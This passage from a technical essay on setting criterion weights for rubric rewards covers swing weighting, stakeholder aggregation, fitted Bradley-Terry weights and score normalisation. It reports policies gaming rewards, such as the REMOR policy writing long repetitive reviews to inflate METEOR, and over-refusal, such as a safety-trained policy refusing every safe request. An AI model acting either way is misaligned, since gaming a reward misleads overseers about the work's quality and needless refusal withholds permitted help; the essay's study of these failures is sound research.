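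Normalising doesn't change the exchange rates. Dividing the ratings of 100, 60 and 30 by 2, 3 and 6 without normalising gives 50, 20 and 5 points per error, which are easier to discuss with the stakeholder. One false sentence, at 50 points, should be as bad as two missing facts and two irrelevant sub-sentences (40 + 10). If the stakeholder disagrees, either a rating is wrong or the harm isn't proportional to the number of errors, perhaps because the first false sentence does more damage than the second. The rate of ten irrelevant sub-sentences to one false sentence is harder to check directly, because no answer in the stated range has that many.

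According to *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*, ranking and then rating $n$ criteria takes only $2(n-1)$ questions, which is 4 for three criteria and 38 for twenty. The review rates the method's risk of bias as moderate to high, though this rating is the researchers' own judgement. One concern it raises is that when people rate each criterion against the previous one, a single bad rating can distort the rest. Rating every swing against the largest avoids this problem, but a mistake about the largest swing still affects all the weights.

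### When training changes the range

Suppose training works and the answers now contain at most one false sentence. The swing from worst to best then removes one false sentence instead of two, so its rating must fall from 100 to 50. That is still 50 points per false sentence, ten times the 5 points for an irrelevant sub-sentence. In a fresh interview, the missing facts would be the largest swing and get 100, with 83 for the false sentence and 50 for the irrelevant sub-sentences, which gives the same exchange rates.

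If the stakeholder keeps the rating at 100, a false sentence now counts as much as twenty irrelevant sub-sentences, although nobody thinks false sentences have become worse. The developer can avoid this by storing the points per error, which remain valid when the range changes.

### How people answer

People usually adjust their weights too little when the range changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects eight earlier studies of this. Several used an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them, and two of them found an average of 0.34. In a 1976 experiment, college students judged other students by their mid-term and final exam grades, and changing the range of the grades had no effect on the weights. Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of six experiments. The exception used artificial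 scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, so familiarity may make the problem worse.

The index depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a 1995 study by Fischer, it was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they stated how much of one thing they would give up for another. Swing weighting therefore reduces the error considerably but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, a stakeholder who makes only a third of the necessary reduction lowers the rating from 100 to 83 instead of 50, and a false sentence then counts as about 17 irrelevant sub-sentences.

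Parnell and Trainor noticed something similar in their teaching. Students say they understand swing weights but go back to rating importance when they know the subject well. Parnell and Trainor's remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the size of the range down the side. A group first places each criterion in a cell, and each criterion must then get more weight than any other that is less important and has a smaller range. The grid also records the reasons for the weights, which helps when someone later questions them.

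Ratings also tend to bunch together. If we divide the seven mean ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed by their sum, we get weights between 0.10 and 0.16 (equal weights would each be 0.14). Some of this bunching comes from averaging the ratings of people who disagree, but 33 participants gave all seven qualities the same rating. In the swing example, moving every normalised weight halfway towards an equal weight of one third would cut the rate from ten irrelevant sub-sentences per false sentence to about five.

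A pull towards equal weights also makes the result depend on how finely the developer divides the criteria, an effect decision analysts call splitting bias. Suppose the interviewer splits irrelevance into repetition, digression and padding, each with a range of 0 to 2 and a true swing rating of 10. Their weights should still add up to 0.158. If the stakeholder moves halfway towards equal weights for the five criteria, the three weights add up to 0.38, more than the 0.36 for false sentences. The interviewer can test for this by asking about irrelevance both as a whole and in parts.

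PRISM also lets researchers compare what people say is important with what they reward. After the survey, participants rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured text features meant to match the qualities in the survey, and found that people who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded the matching feature more. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature was associated with only 0.09 more rating points among people whose priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey never mentioned, had a much clearer association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation.

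Some of the text features were poor measures, which partly explains this result. The feature for factuality was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, which had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the difference rose to 0.93 points. So stated priorities reflect what people value, but they are a weak guide to the features a reward can measure. Comments about concrete features were a better guide, as people who asked for shorter answers in other conversations also rewarded length less in their ratings. This is encouraging for swing weighting, which asks about concrete changes, although the study didn't test it.

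### Fixed scales

Monat argues that it is better to fix the scales than to keep asking people to adjust their weights. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the available options. A global scale runs from what the person would call terrible to what they would call excellent, based on wider experience. In Monat's example, a buyer is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. On local scales from 0 to 10, the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0. The cheapest then beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although the most expensive is better in every other respect and costs only $200 more. If the price scale runs from $20,000 to $12,000 instead, the three prices score 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, and the most expensive car wins.

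Monat tested the idea on 42 students and staff at a US university, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. With global scales and ordinary importance ratings, the best car came first and the middle car second for everyone. With local scales and swing weights, the best car still came first for 41 of the 42, but the cheapest came above the middle one for six. In an experiment with televisions, 23% made the corresponding choice, and for electric guitars the methods hardly differed. In the car experiment, the median swing weight for price was 0.33 among people for whom the methods disagreed and 0.11 among the rest. The first group had apparently weighted price in general rather than the $200 difference between the cars.

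This is good evidence that some people ignore the range even in a swing question, but weaker evidence that global scales give better answers. Monat chose cases in which local scales were likely to fail. The middle car cost $100 more than the cheapest and was better by only one mile per gallon and one point of style, so preferring the cheapest isn't obviously a mistake. Importance ratings make sense on a global scale only if people have the scale's endpoints in mind when they give the ratings, and Monat hypothesizes that they do. The participants' idea of a very poor price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so two people who gave price the same weight could still value a dollar quite differently.

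For training, it is probably best to combine fixed scales with swing questions. For example, the developer could state a range of 0 to 5 false sentences, ask stakeholders to rate the swing from 5 to 0, and keep that range throughout training. The swing rating measures the value of the whole move from 5 to 0, and the score records only how much of that move an answer achieves, so this doesn't count the range twice, which is Monat's worry.

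### Ranking the swings

Some stakeholders can put swings in order but don't trust themselves to give numbers. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys formulas that turn a ranking into weights. The best known is the rank order centroid. For the criterion in position $i$ of $N$, the weight is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=i}^{N}\frac{1}{j}.$$

This is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. Simpler formulas make the weights proportional to 3, 2 and 1 (rank sum) or to 1, 1/2 and 1/3 (rank reciprocal). Applied to the swing example, they give these results:

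| Method | False sentences | Missing facts | Irrelevant sub-sentences | Irrelevant sub-sentences per false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing ratings | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 10 |
| Rank order centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 16.5 |
| Rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 9 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 9 |
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3 |

All three formulas are closer to the stakeholder's view than equal weights are, but they differ by nearly a factor of two, and the gap grows with the number of criteria. With ten criteria, the rank order centroid formula gives the top criterion 29 times the weight of the bottom one, while rank sum gives it ten times.

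Researchers compare such formulas in simulations that draw "true" weights at random, give each formula only their ranking, and count how often the formula's weights pick the same best option as the true weights. Barron and Barrett found in 1996 that the rank order centroid beat the other methods in the table. Danielson and Ekenberg later reported better results for their own formulas, while a 2024 review found no clear winner when only a ranking is available. The results depend on how the simulation draws the true weights. Picking the right option from a short list is also an easier test than training, where the policy can exploit any exchange rate that is slightly off.

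### Asking a language model instead

Swing weighting seems to have been tried very little in training language models. Many rubric methods use another language model to judge how important the criteria are. For their experiments with preset weights, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to distribute a total weight of 1 over the criteria for each question, according to their relevance and importance, but didn't state any ranges. Leaving out the ranges matters little for yes/no criteria, which can only swing from failing to passing. But their rubrics also contain graded criteria such as clarity and depth, and asking how important these are without giving ranges is as incomplete as the question in the PRISM survey. Physicians assigned the points in HealthBench to yes/no criteria, so these points are perhaps the closest thing to swing weights from clinicians.

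*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a language model compare two criteria at a time. The weights are meant to prevent cases like a wrong answer about the capital of France outscoring the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if both verdicts agree. The preferred criterion then gets a fixed ratio $\alpha$ over the other. If the verdicts are circular (A above B, B above C and C above A), the model reconsiders all the pairs. The weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, a standard choice for the weights that best fit such a table.

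With three criteria in a clear order, the calculation gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 if $\alpha$ is 2, and 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14 if it is 3. The top criterion counts 2.5 times as much as the bottom one when $\alpha$ is 2, and 4.3 times as much when it is 3. The model's judgements therefore determine only the order, and the developer's choice of $\alpha$ determines the exchange rates. Yang and colleagues report that their weights agree with preference labels better than equal or directly assigned weights do, and produce better policies. This supports using the method to improve on equal weights, but no stakeholder has endorsed the trade-offs.

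*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) goes further and fits the weights to answer rankings produced by the model being trained. One reason to rely on models is the number of comparisons required. A rubric with ten criteria needs 90 under Yang and colleagues' method, and every prompt has its own rubric. People can't do that for thousands of prompts, but they could rate the swings for a dozen broad error types, and a model could then assign each criterion to one of those types.

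### Whose weights

A developer who asks people for weights must decide whom to ask. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for UK officials, lists several possible groups, including experts, ministers, the public and the people directly affected by a decision. It suggests that the informed preferences of people as a whole are a broadly satisfactory standard, so far as anyone can measure and average them. Beyond that, it only advises analysts to address the question explicitly.

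For a medical assistant, the stakeholders to ask could include patients, their relatives and the clinicians who have to correct its mistakes. Clinicians can say what a wrong dose is likely to do, while patients know better how much a long, rambling answer bothers them. Some people affected by a model's errors never use the product. If a model falsely accuses someone of a crime, a survey of its users will include that person only by chance.

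*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a formula for combining the weights of seven groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities. Each group's influence is proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ rises with the group's expertise and impact. A group whose $u$ is 1 higher than another's has about 2.7 times the influence, and a group whose $u$ is 3 higher has about 20 times. Whoever scores expertise and impact therefore largely decides whose views prevail, and the formula can make that decision look more technical than it is.

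### What averaging does

Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure for groups. Everyone distributes 100 points over the criteria, taking the ranges into account, and people with unusual answers explain their reasons. The group votes again until it agrees on how to rank the criteria. Then each person assigns weights consistent with this ranking, and the group averages them, discusses the remaining differences and repeats the process if necessary. Discussion can remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding an error or its consequences. Averaging combines the views that still differ, and the result depends on what the group averages.

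Suppose a developer has three saved versions of a policy, which differ only in false and irrelevant text.

| Version | False sentences per answer | Irrelevant sub-sentences per answer | Best if one false sentence counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.6 | 1 | fewer than 5 irrelevant ones |
| Medium | 0.4 | 2 | 5 to 20 irrelevant ones |
| Detailed | 0.3 | 4 | more than 20 irrelevant ones |

A user in a hurry considers one false sentence as bad as 2 irrelevant sub-sentences, and a clinician considers it as bad as 30. The average of these rates is 16, which favours the medium version. The same views can also be expressed as one irrelevant sub-sentence being as bad as 1/2 or 1/30 of a false sentence. The average of those fractions is equivalent to a rate of 3.75, which favours the brief version. Scaling each person's weights per error to add up to 1 before averaging gives a rate of about 4.5,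 which also favours the brief version.

The geometric mean of the two rates is 7.7 whichever way round we state them, which makes it the safer way to average exchange rates. Here it favours the medium version. It is still a compromise that neither person proposed, and a developer who publishes only the result conceals that one stakeholder's rate was fifteen times the other's.

### Keeping more than one set of weights

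The developer can instead keep every set of weights that the stakeholders find acceptable and see which conclusions hold under all these sets. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) applied this to the question of how to manage an invasive crayfish in Sweden. The authorities had six options, from doing nothing to draining the water and using a biocide. An expert with more than 30 years of experience gave ranges instead of exact weights.

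The expert chose between a certain one-step increase in harm to wildlife and a gamble that risked making the work two steps harder to carry out. The expert preferred the certain harm when the gamble had a 60% chance of going wrong, and the gamble when the chance was 35%. The harm to wildlife was therefore between 35% and 60% as bad as the extra difficulty. All the questions started from a realistic situation because Sahlin and colleagues think experts find it hard to imagine almost everything at its worst, which is where swing weighting usually starts. The ranges alone excluded two options, and a closer analysis excluded a third.

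A developer can do the same with the three error types. If the stakeholder says the swing for missing facts is worth between 50 and 75 points, one false sentence counts as much as two to three missing facts. Removing a false sentence is worthwhile if doing so leaves out one more fact, but not if it leaves out four more, whatever the exact weight. The training algorithm needs a single number, so the developer still has to pick one set of weights for each run, but can use the whole range to choose between finished policies.

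More questions can narrow the range. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes asking people to compare pairs of invented outcomes, chosen so that each answer rules out a large part of the remaining weights. The number of questions then grows only slightly faster than the number of criteria. The answers can never contradict each other, because no question asks about something that earlier answers have settled. But this also means that one careless answer can permanently exclude the right weights without any later answer revealing the mistake. The paper reports no experiment with people. Repeating a few questions would make the process longer but would show how consistent the answers are.

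Often the developer doesn't need exact weights. In the example with three versions, the medium one is best at any rate from 5 to 20, so it makes no difference whether a stakeholder says 8 or 15. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating exactly how far each weight can change before a ranking changes, without trying many values. Such an interval covers only the options being compared. A new training run at a rate of 15 might produce a fourth version that is better than all three, so the developer should train at several rates before concluding that the choice is stable.

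When no version is best under all the acceptable weights, the developer can choose the one that could turn out least badly. The regret of a policy is the difference between its value and that of the best policy under the same weights. If $V_w(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under weights $w$, and $W$ is the set of acceptable weights, the minimax regret rule chooses the policy that achieves

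$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w\in W}\left[\max_{\pi'}V_w(\pi')-V_w(\pi)\right].$$

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used the rule to decide which questions to ask. They ran simulations on 20 small decision problems, each with 50 unknown reward values. Asking only about values that could affect the regret, they found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes/no questions on average, while about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The simulated users never made mistakes, and the calculation is far too demanding for a language model's full range of possible policies. It is easy for a handful of saved versions, though. These are the regrets in the example, measured in irrelevant sub-sentences per answer:

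| Version | Regret for the user (rate 2) | Regret for the clinician (rate 30) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Detailed | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The rule chooses the medium version. If we measure regret in false sentences instead, we divide the user's figures by 2 and the clinician's by 30. The largest regrets become 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2, and the rule chooses the brief version. Comparing two people's regrets requires a common unit, just as adding scores for two error types does. The exchange rates alone don't supply one. The problem is less serious when a single stakeholder is unsure about the weights, because that person can say which unit has a stable value for them.

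A developer can also avoid the compromise by training separate models. Wu and colleagues trained policies with three different relevance weights, and these could suit readers who prefer different answer lengths. In the example, the user would get the brief version and the clinician the detailed one. Compared with getting the medium version, the user's gain is equivalent to removing 0.6 irrelevant sub-sentences per answer, and the clinician's to removing 1. These gains hardly justify training, testing and maintaining a second model. They would be larger if the medium version were worse or the groups disagreed about more types of error.

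Tailoring a model to each individual looks less promising for now. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people differ consistently in how much they reward certain features, especially length. But with about six conversations per person, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11 points. Separate models for a few groups with clearly different needs are more realistic. They suit disagreements about length or detail, where each group's choice affects its own members. But if one group accepts more false statements about other people in exchange for livelier answers, giving that group its own model leaves the people described in those statements worse off.

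## Inferring weights from judgements of whole outputs

Swing weighting asks people to judge improvements that they have to imagine. A developer can instead show them two complete answers, ask which is better, and find the weights that best predict their choices. (The pairwise method of Yang and colleagues is different, because it compares criteria with each other, not answers.)

### From choices to weights

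The usual model is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of error counts in place of a reward model's score. If answer $A$ contains $n_k(A)$ errors of type $k$, the probability that people prefer $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_k w_k\,[\,n_k(B)-n_k(A)\,]\right)}.$$

A program finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable under the formula. With these weights, removing one error of type $k$, with everything else unchanged, multiplies the odds that people choose the answer by $e^{w_k}$.

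Suppose the fitted weights are 1.0 for a false sentence and 0.2 for an irrelevant clause. People should choose an answer with one fewer false sentence 73% of the time, and an answer with one fewer irrelevant clause 55% of the time. They should split evenly between an answer with one extra false sentence and an answer with five extra irrelevant clauses. If people chose more erratically, both weights would shrink, but their ratio would stay about the same.

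The method needs few comparisons because it estimates few weights. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score answers on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and fitted one weight to each feature. Models fitted to two separate sets of comparisons gave scores consistent with each other once each set had more than about 500 comparisons. Ordinary reward models trained on the same amounts of data agreed much less.

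Go and colleagues standardised the scores, so each weight refers to a change of one standard deviation. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the weights were 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality. With the smaller Flan-T5, they were 0.244 and 0.227. Detail counted 1.26 times as much as factuality with GPT-3.5 and 1.07 times as much with Flan-T5, although the human choices came from the same dataset.

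### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI used fitted weights to train models to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used a simplified example of a safety policy and broke it into simple statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the reward is

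$$R=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The weights came from rankings that the written policy implied, not from people's choices. For a request that the model should refuse, Mu and colleagues generated an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimised the average of

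$$\max\,(0,\;1+R_{\text{worse}}-R_{\text{better}})$$

over all pairs. This loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point more than the worse one. It asks for the same margin whether the worse answer is a preachy refusal or a set of criminal instructions, so the weights reproduce the policy's order without saying how much worse one fault is than another. Fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response are enough.

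Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with weights set by hand. For the hand-set version, they sorted answers into five classes, with values from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. In a second version, they multiplied these values by ten. The table shows the results for a medium-sized model, with a model trained on human safety ratings for comparison.

| Source of the safety reward | Outputs without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
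|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

(The paper's appendix appears to have the headings of the first two columns swapped. The order here matches its text and its main results.)

The fitted weights gave the fewest needless refusals, but also the most unsafe outputs. Compared with the larger hand-set weights, they raised the share of safe requests answered by 6.0 percentage points and the share of unsafe outputs by 4.1. They are therefore the better choice only if a point of unsafe outputs is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals. The fitted weights also score higher on the paper's summary measure, an F1 score in which the two percentages count symmetrically (94.1 against 92.9), but each score has a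 standard error of nearly 1 point. The fitted version could also weight about 20 features separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the weights rather than choosing them by hand.

Mu and colleagues' method was clearly better at avoiding needless refusals than training on human safety ratings. When researchers judged the outputs of a larger model trained with the method, they found that it answered 97.0% of safe requests, compared with 84.7% for the model trained on human ratings. They found no forbidden content in 97.3% of its outputs, compared with 100% for the model trained on human ratings.

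### Negative weights in REMOR

Weights fitted to real choices can have signs that are undesirable for training. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. They scored each review on eight aspects, including criticism, examples and suggestions, and on METEOR, which measures how closely its wording matches the manuscript's. They then fitted weights for the nine scores to 130 comparisons between reviews.

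Five of the nine weights were negative in the standard Bradley–Terry fit. The weight was −0.20 for criticism and −0.74 for examples, so a policy trained on these weights would get a higher reward by criticising less and giving fewer examples. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest that people see criticism as a net negative. That may be true, but 130 comparisons are too few to establish the signs of nine weights, and each sign also depends on which other scores are in the formula.

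Taechoyotin and Acuna considered negative weights unreasonable, so they repeated the fit allowing only positive ones. After rescaling to a total of 9, METEOR had a weight of 8.67, "suggestions" 0.16, "importance and relevance" 0.11, and the other six aspects the minimum of 0.01. Part of the imbalance comes from differences in scale, since METEOR peaked at around 0.1 when they trained with equal weights, while the easiest aspects reached 0.8. But even a METEOR score of 0.1 adds 0.87 to the reward, whereas a review consisting entirely of suggestions would get only 0.16 for them.

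The policy trained on these weights wrote long, repetitive reviews, probably because longer reviews can match more of the manuscript. Taechoyotin and Acuna judged the policy trained with equal weights to be better, though they didn't run a blind comparison with human readers. The people who compared reviews may well have valued relevance to the manuscript. METEOR was a passable measure of relevance in reviews that nobody had optimised for it, but no longer was once it supplied almost the whole reward.

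### Lower weights for high-entropy rules

A developer can also set weights by how well each score seems to work, without fitting them to choices. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, a paper at the AAAI conference, had a language model rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes. For each rule they calculated how often the answer that people preferred got the higher rating. They also calculated the entropy of the ratings,

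$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z),$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers that got rating $z$ on rule $k$. Entropy is zero if all answers get the same rating and highest if every rating is equally common. Rules with higher entropy predicted people's preferences less well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. ENCORE therefore sets the weights to

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}.$$

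The adjustment is mild. With five possible ratings and natural logarithms, entropy can't exceed 1.61, so no rule can get more than about 2.2 times the weight of another.

Li and colleagues argue that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses. They also prove that a rule gets a weight near zero in a Bradley–Terry fit that starts from zero if its ratings are no higher for the preferred answer than for the other one. But the proof is about uninformative rules, and a high-entropy rule can be informative. If half of all answers break a rule and a perfect judge marks each one pass or fail, the ratings have the highest entropy that two values allow. A rule that nearly every answer passes has low entropy even if the judge is often wrong about the exceptions. The correlation is strong for these ten rules, but a developer should check it before relying on it for others.

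On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE picked the right answer in 88.5% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small neural network that learned how to combine the rules. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, ENCORE beat equal weights by 83.1% to 77.7%, mostly through a gain on a different test. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with these weights, so it is unclear whether the weights would improve one.

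ENCORE's weights reflect how reliable the ratings are, which may have little to do with how much a violation matters. If the judge model can't tell when an answer reveals private information, its privacy ratings deserve less trust, but revealing that information is just as harmful. Improving the judge's instructions for rating privacy would address the problem more directly than lowering the weight on privacy.

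### Errors that people overlook

People's choices can only show how important an error is if they notice it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 and another group to mark ten types of error in them. They fitted weights that predicted the ratings from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request said had much smaller weights.

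Four error types, including harmful content and bad grammar, got no weight. Each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so there was almost no evidence for estimating their weights. A developer who used these weights as a reward would not penalise harmful content, although nobody had judged it harmless. Mu and colleagues had a related problem with their human safety data. Only a third of the examples for safe requests included a badly rated refusal, and the first policy trained on that data refused every safe request in their tests.

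Confident writing makes factual errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 outputs for each error type. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality also had a correlation of 0.68. Weights fitted to such judgements could therefore reward a model for sounding confident and penalise factual errors too little.

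These models are old, but newer studies also find that people miss errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of two long answers. Annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and, in the rest, picked the answer without the planted errors only 77% of the time.

People also seem to forgive an error when the rest of the text is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied datasets in which annotators had labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but on two of the four datasets the human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than this rule for all five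 models. On the other two datasets, they did so for three of the five.

Between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the dataset, contained at least one sentence that all five models judged unsupported. A manual check of 78 such sentences confirmed 61 as errors. If annotators judge a summary by averaging over its sentences, one false sentence counts for half of the judgement in a two-sentence summary but a tenth in a ten-sentence one. The fitted penalty for a falsehood then depends on the length of the texts in the data.

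Citations pose a similar problem, because checking them takes effort. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. In an analysis of about 800 conversations, citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.273. A training signal with these weights would reward a policy almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so better answers may contain more citations of both kinds.

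The weights also depend on who judges. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers to scientific questions from researchers, who clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these comparisons. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely. The researchers' expertise and access to the sources probably both help explain the contrast with Search Arena, although the questions also differed.

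### Correlation, noise and thresholds

Even if annotators notice every error, the fit can split the weight wrongly between errors that tend to occur together. Suppose the true weights are 1.0 for a false sentence and 0.2 for a missing citation, and answers with more of one nearly always have more of the other. Weights of 0.6 and 0.6, or 1.3 and −0.1, would predict people's choices almost as well. If the two counts have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

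This does little harm when the weights only have to predict more choices of the same kind. During training, however, the policy can change one error without the other. If both weights are 0.6, it could get as much reward for adding a citation to a false sentence as for correcting the sentence.

Hou and colleagues checked for this problem and found little of it. Correlation between their features raised the standard errors by at most 40%. But a weight can still change when the analysis includes different features. *SciArena* reports that its voters preferred longer answers, with a weight of 0.141. Hou and colleagues found no significant effect of length after accounting for the citations, how much unique content each answer had and which models wrote the answers. The weight on length in *SciArena* may have reflected the amount of content in longer answers.

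Noise in the scores also lowers the fitted weights. Suppose half of all answers contain an error, a detector is right about 80% of them whether or not the error is there, and people value avoiding the error at $v$. An ordinary linear regression on the detector's verdicts gives a weight of $0.6v$, because an answer it flags is only 60 percentage points more likely to contain the error than one it doesn't flag. A logistic fit behaves similarly. When the same detector supplies the reward, a real error raises the chance of a flag by only 60 points, so the noise reduces the penalty a second time, to an average of $0.6\times0.6v=0.36v$. An equally bad error with a perfect detector would receive the full penalty of $v$.

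A third difficulty is that people's judgements may not follow a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that a linear fit can then rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance if some combinations of scores are much more common in the data than others. For example, readers might stop trusting an answer after its first false sentence and hardly care about further ones. If every answer in the comparisons has at least two false sentences, the fitted weight for falsehood is close to zero, and irrelevance seems to matter more. Once training has reduced the number of false sentences to one or none, falsehood matters most, but its weight is still close to zero.

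Kitch and Shah's alternative assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall judgement. It stays close to a weighted sum unless the data support something more complicated. On hotel ratings, it removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could eliminate, although this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. The resulting function has no fixed exchange rates between criteria, so a developer would have to use the whole function as the reward or use the rates that apply to the answers the policy currently produces.

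### Comparing answers with the errors marked

The main advantage of fitted weights is that people judge concrete answers more easily than abstract trade-offs. They don't have to keep a range in mind or put a number on anything, and the earlier evidence on importance ratings shows that people do both badly. Single choices are noisy, though. In a check of 100 votes from Search Arena, experts agreed with the user 68% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 50% for guessing. Random disagreement averages out over thousands of votes, but errors that most people overlook still get too little weight however many votes a developer collects.

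Direct questions avoid that problem because the interviewer tells the stakeholder which sentences are false. The two methods can therefore give different rates. If one false sentence is as bad as ten irrelevant clauses, but annotators notice only 40% of false sentences and all of the irrelevant clauses, the fitted rate will be roughly four to one. A large gap between the fitted and stated rates is a reason to check what the annotators missed before using either.

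A developer can also get much of the benefit of both methods by having experts mark the errors first and then asking people to compare the marked answers. People would still judge whole answers, but they wouldn't have to find the errors themselves. The developer could choose pairs in which the error types vary independently, with enough examples of rare and serious errors to estimate their weights. Marking may make people pay more attention to errors than they would in ordinary use. That is probably an improvement for a falsehood that a reader would otherwise believe, but it could make the weight too high for a slightly awkward phrase.

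## Weights set by score scales and normalisation

The weights that a developer takes from severity grades, interviews or fitted choices may differ from those that training applies. If one score varies more than another, or if the software rescales the scores before adding them, how much each error counts relative to the others changes, while the written weights stay the same. Developers can easily miss this because the training settings list only the written weights.

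### Equal weights and unequal influence

Suppose a judge model checks whether an answer cites a source and whether its argument is clear. Citations are easy to spot, so the judge's log-odds average 12 for answers that have one and −10 for answers that don't. Clarity is harder to judge, so the averages are 3 for clear arguments and −1 for unclear ones. If the reward is an equally weighted sum of the two log-odds, then on average a citation raises it by 22 and a clear argument raises it by 4, which makes a citation count 5.5 times as much as clarity.

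*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls the gap between the two averages the reward gain of criterion $k$, written $\Delta_k$. If the criterion's written weight is $w_k$, its effective weight is $w_k\Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. At equal written weights, a criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore had about 2.5 times the effective weight of one that was one standard deviation below it. The gain depends on how ambiguous the criterion is and how well the judge can verify it, which have little to do with how important the criterion is.

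The paper splits the difference between two answers' average scores on $K$ criteria into three parts. If answer $i$ meets $S_i$ criteria and answer $j$ meets $S_j$, and $Y_{ik}$ is 1 when answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk}).$$

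The first part is the difference if every criterion had the average gain $\bar\Delta$. The second comes from the unequal gains. The third comes from noise, which is how far each score is from the judge's average for answers that likewise meet or fail that criterion.
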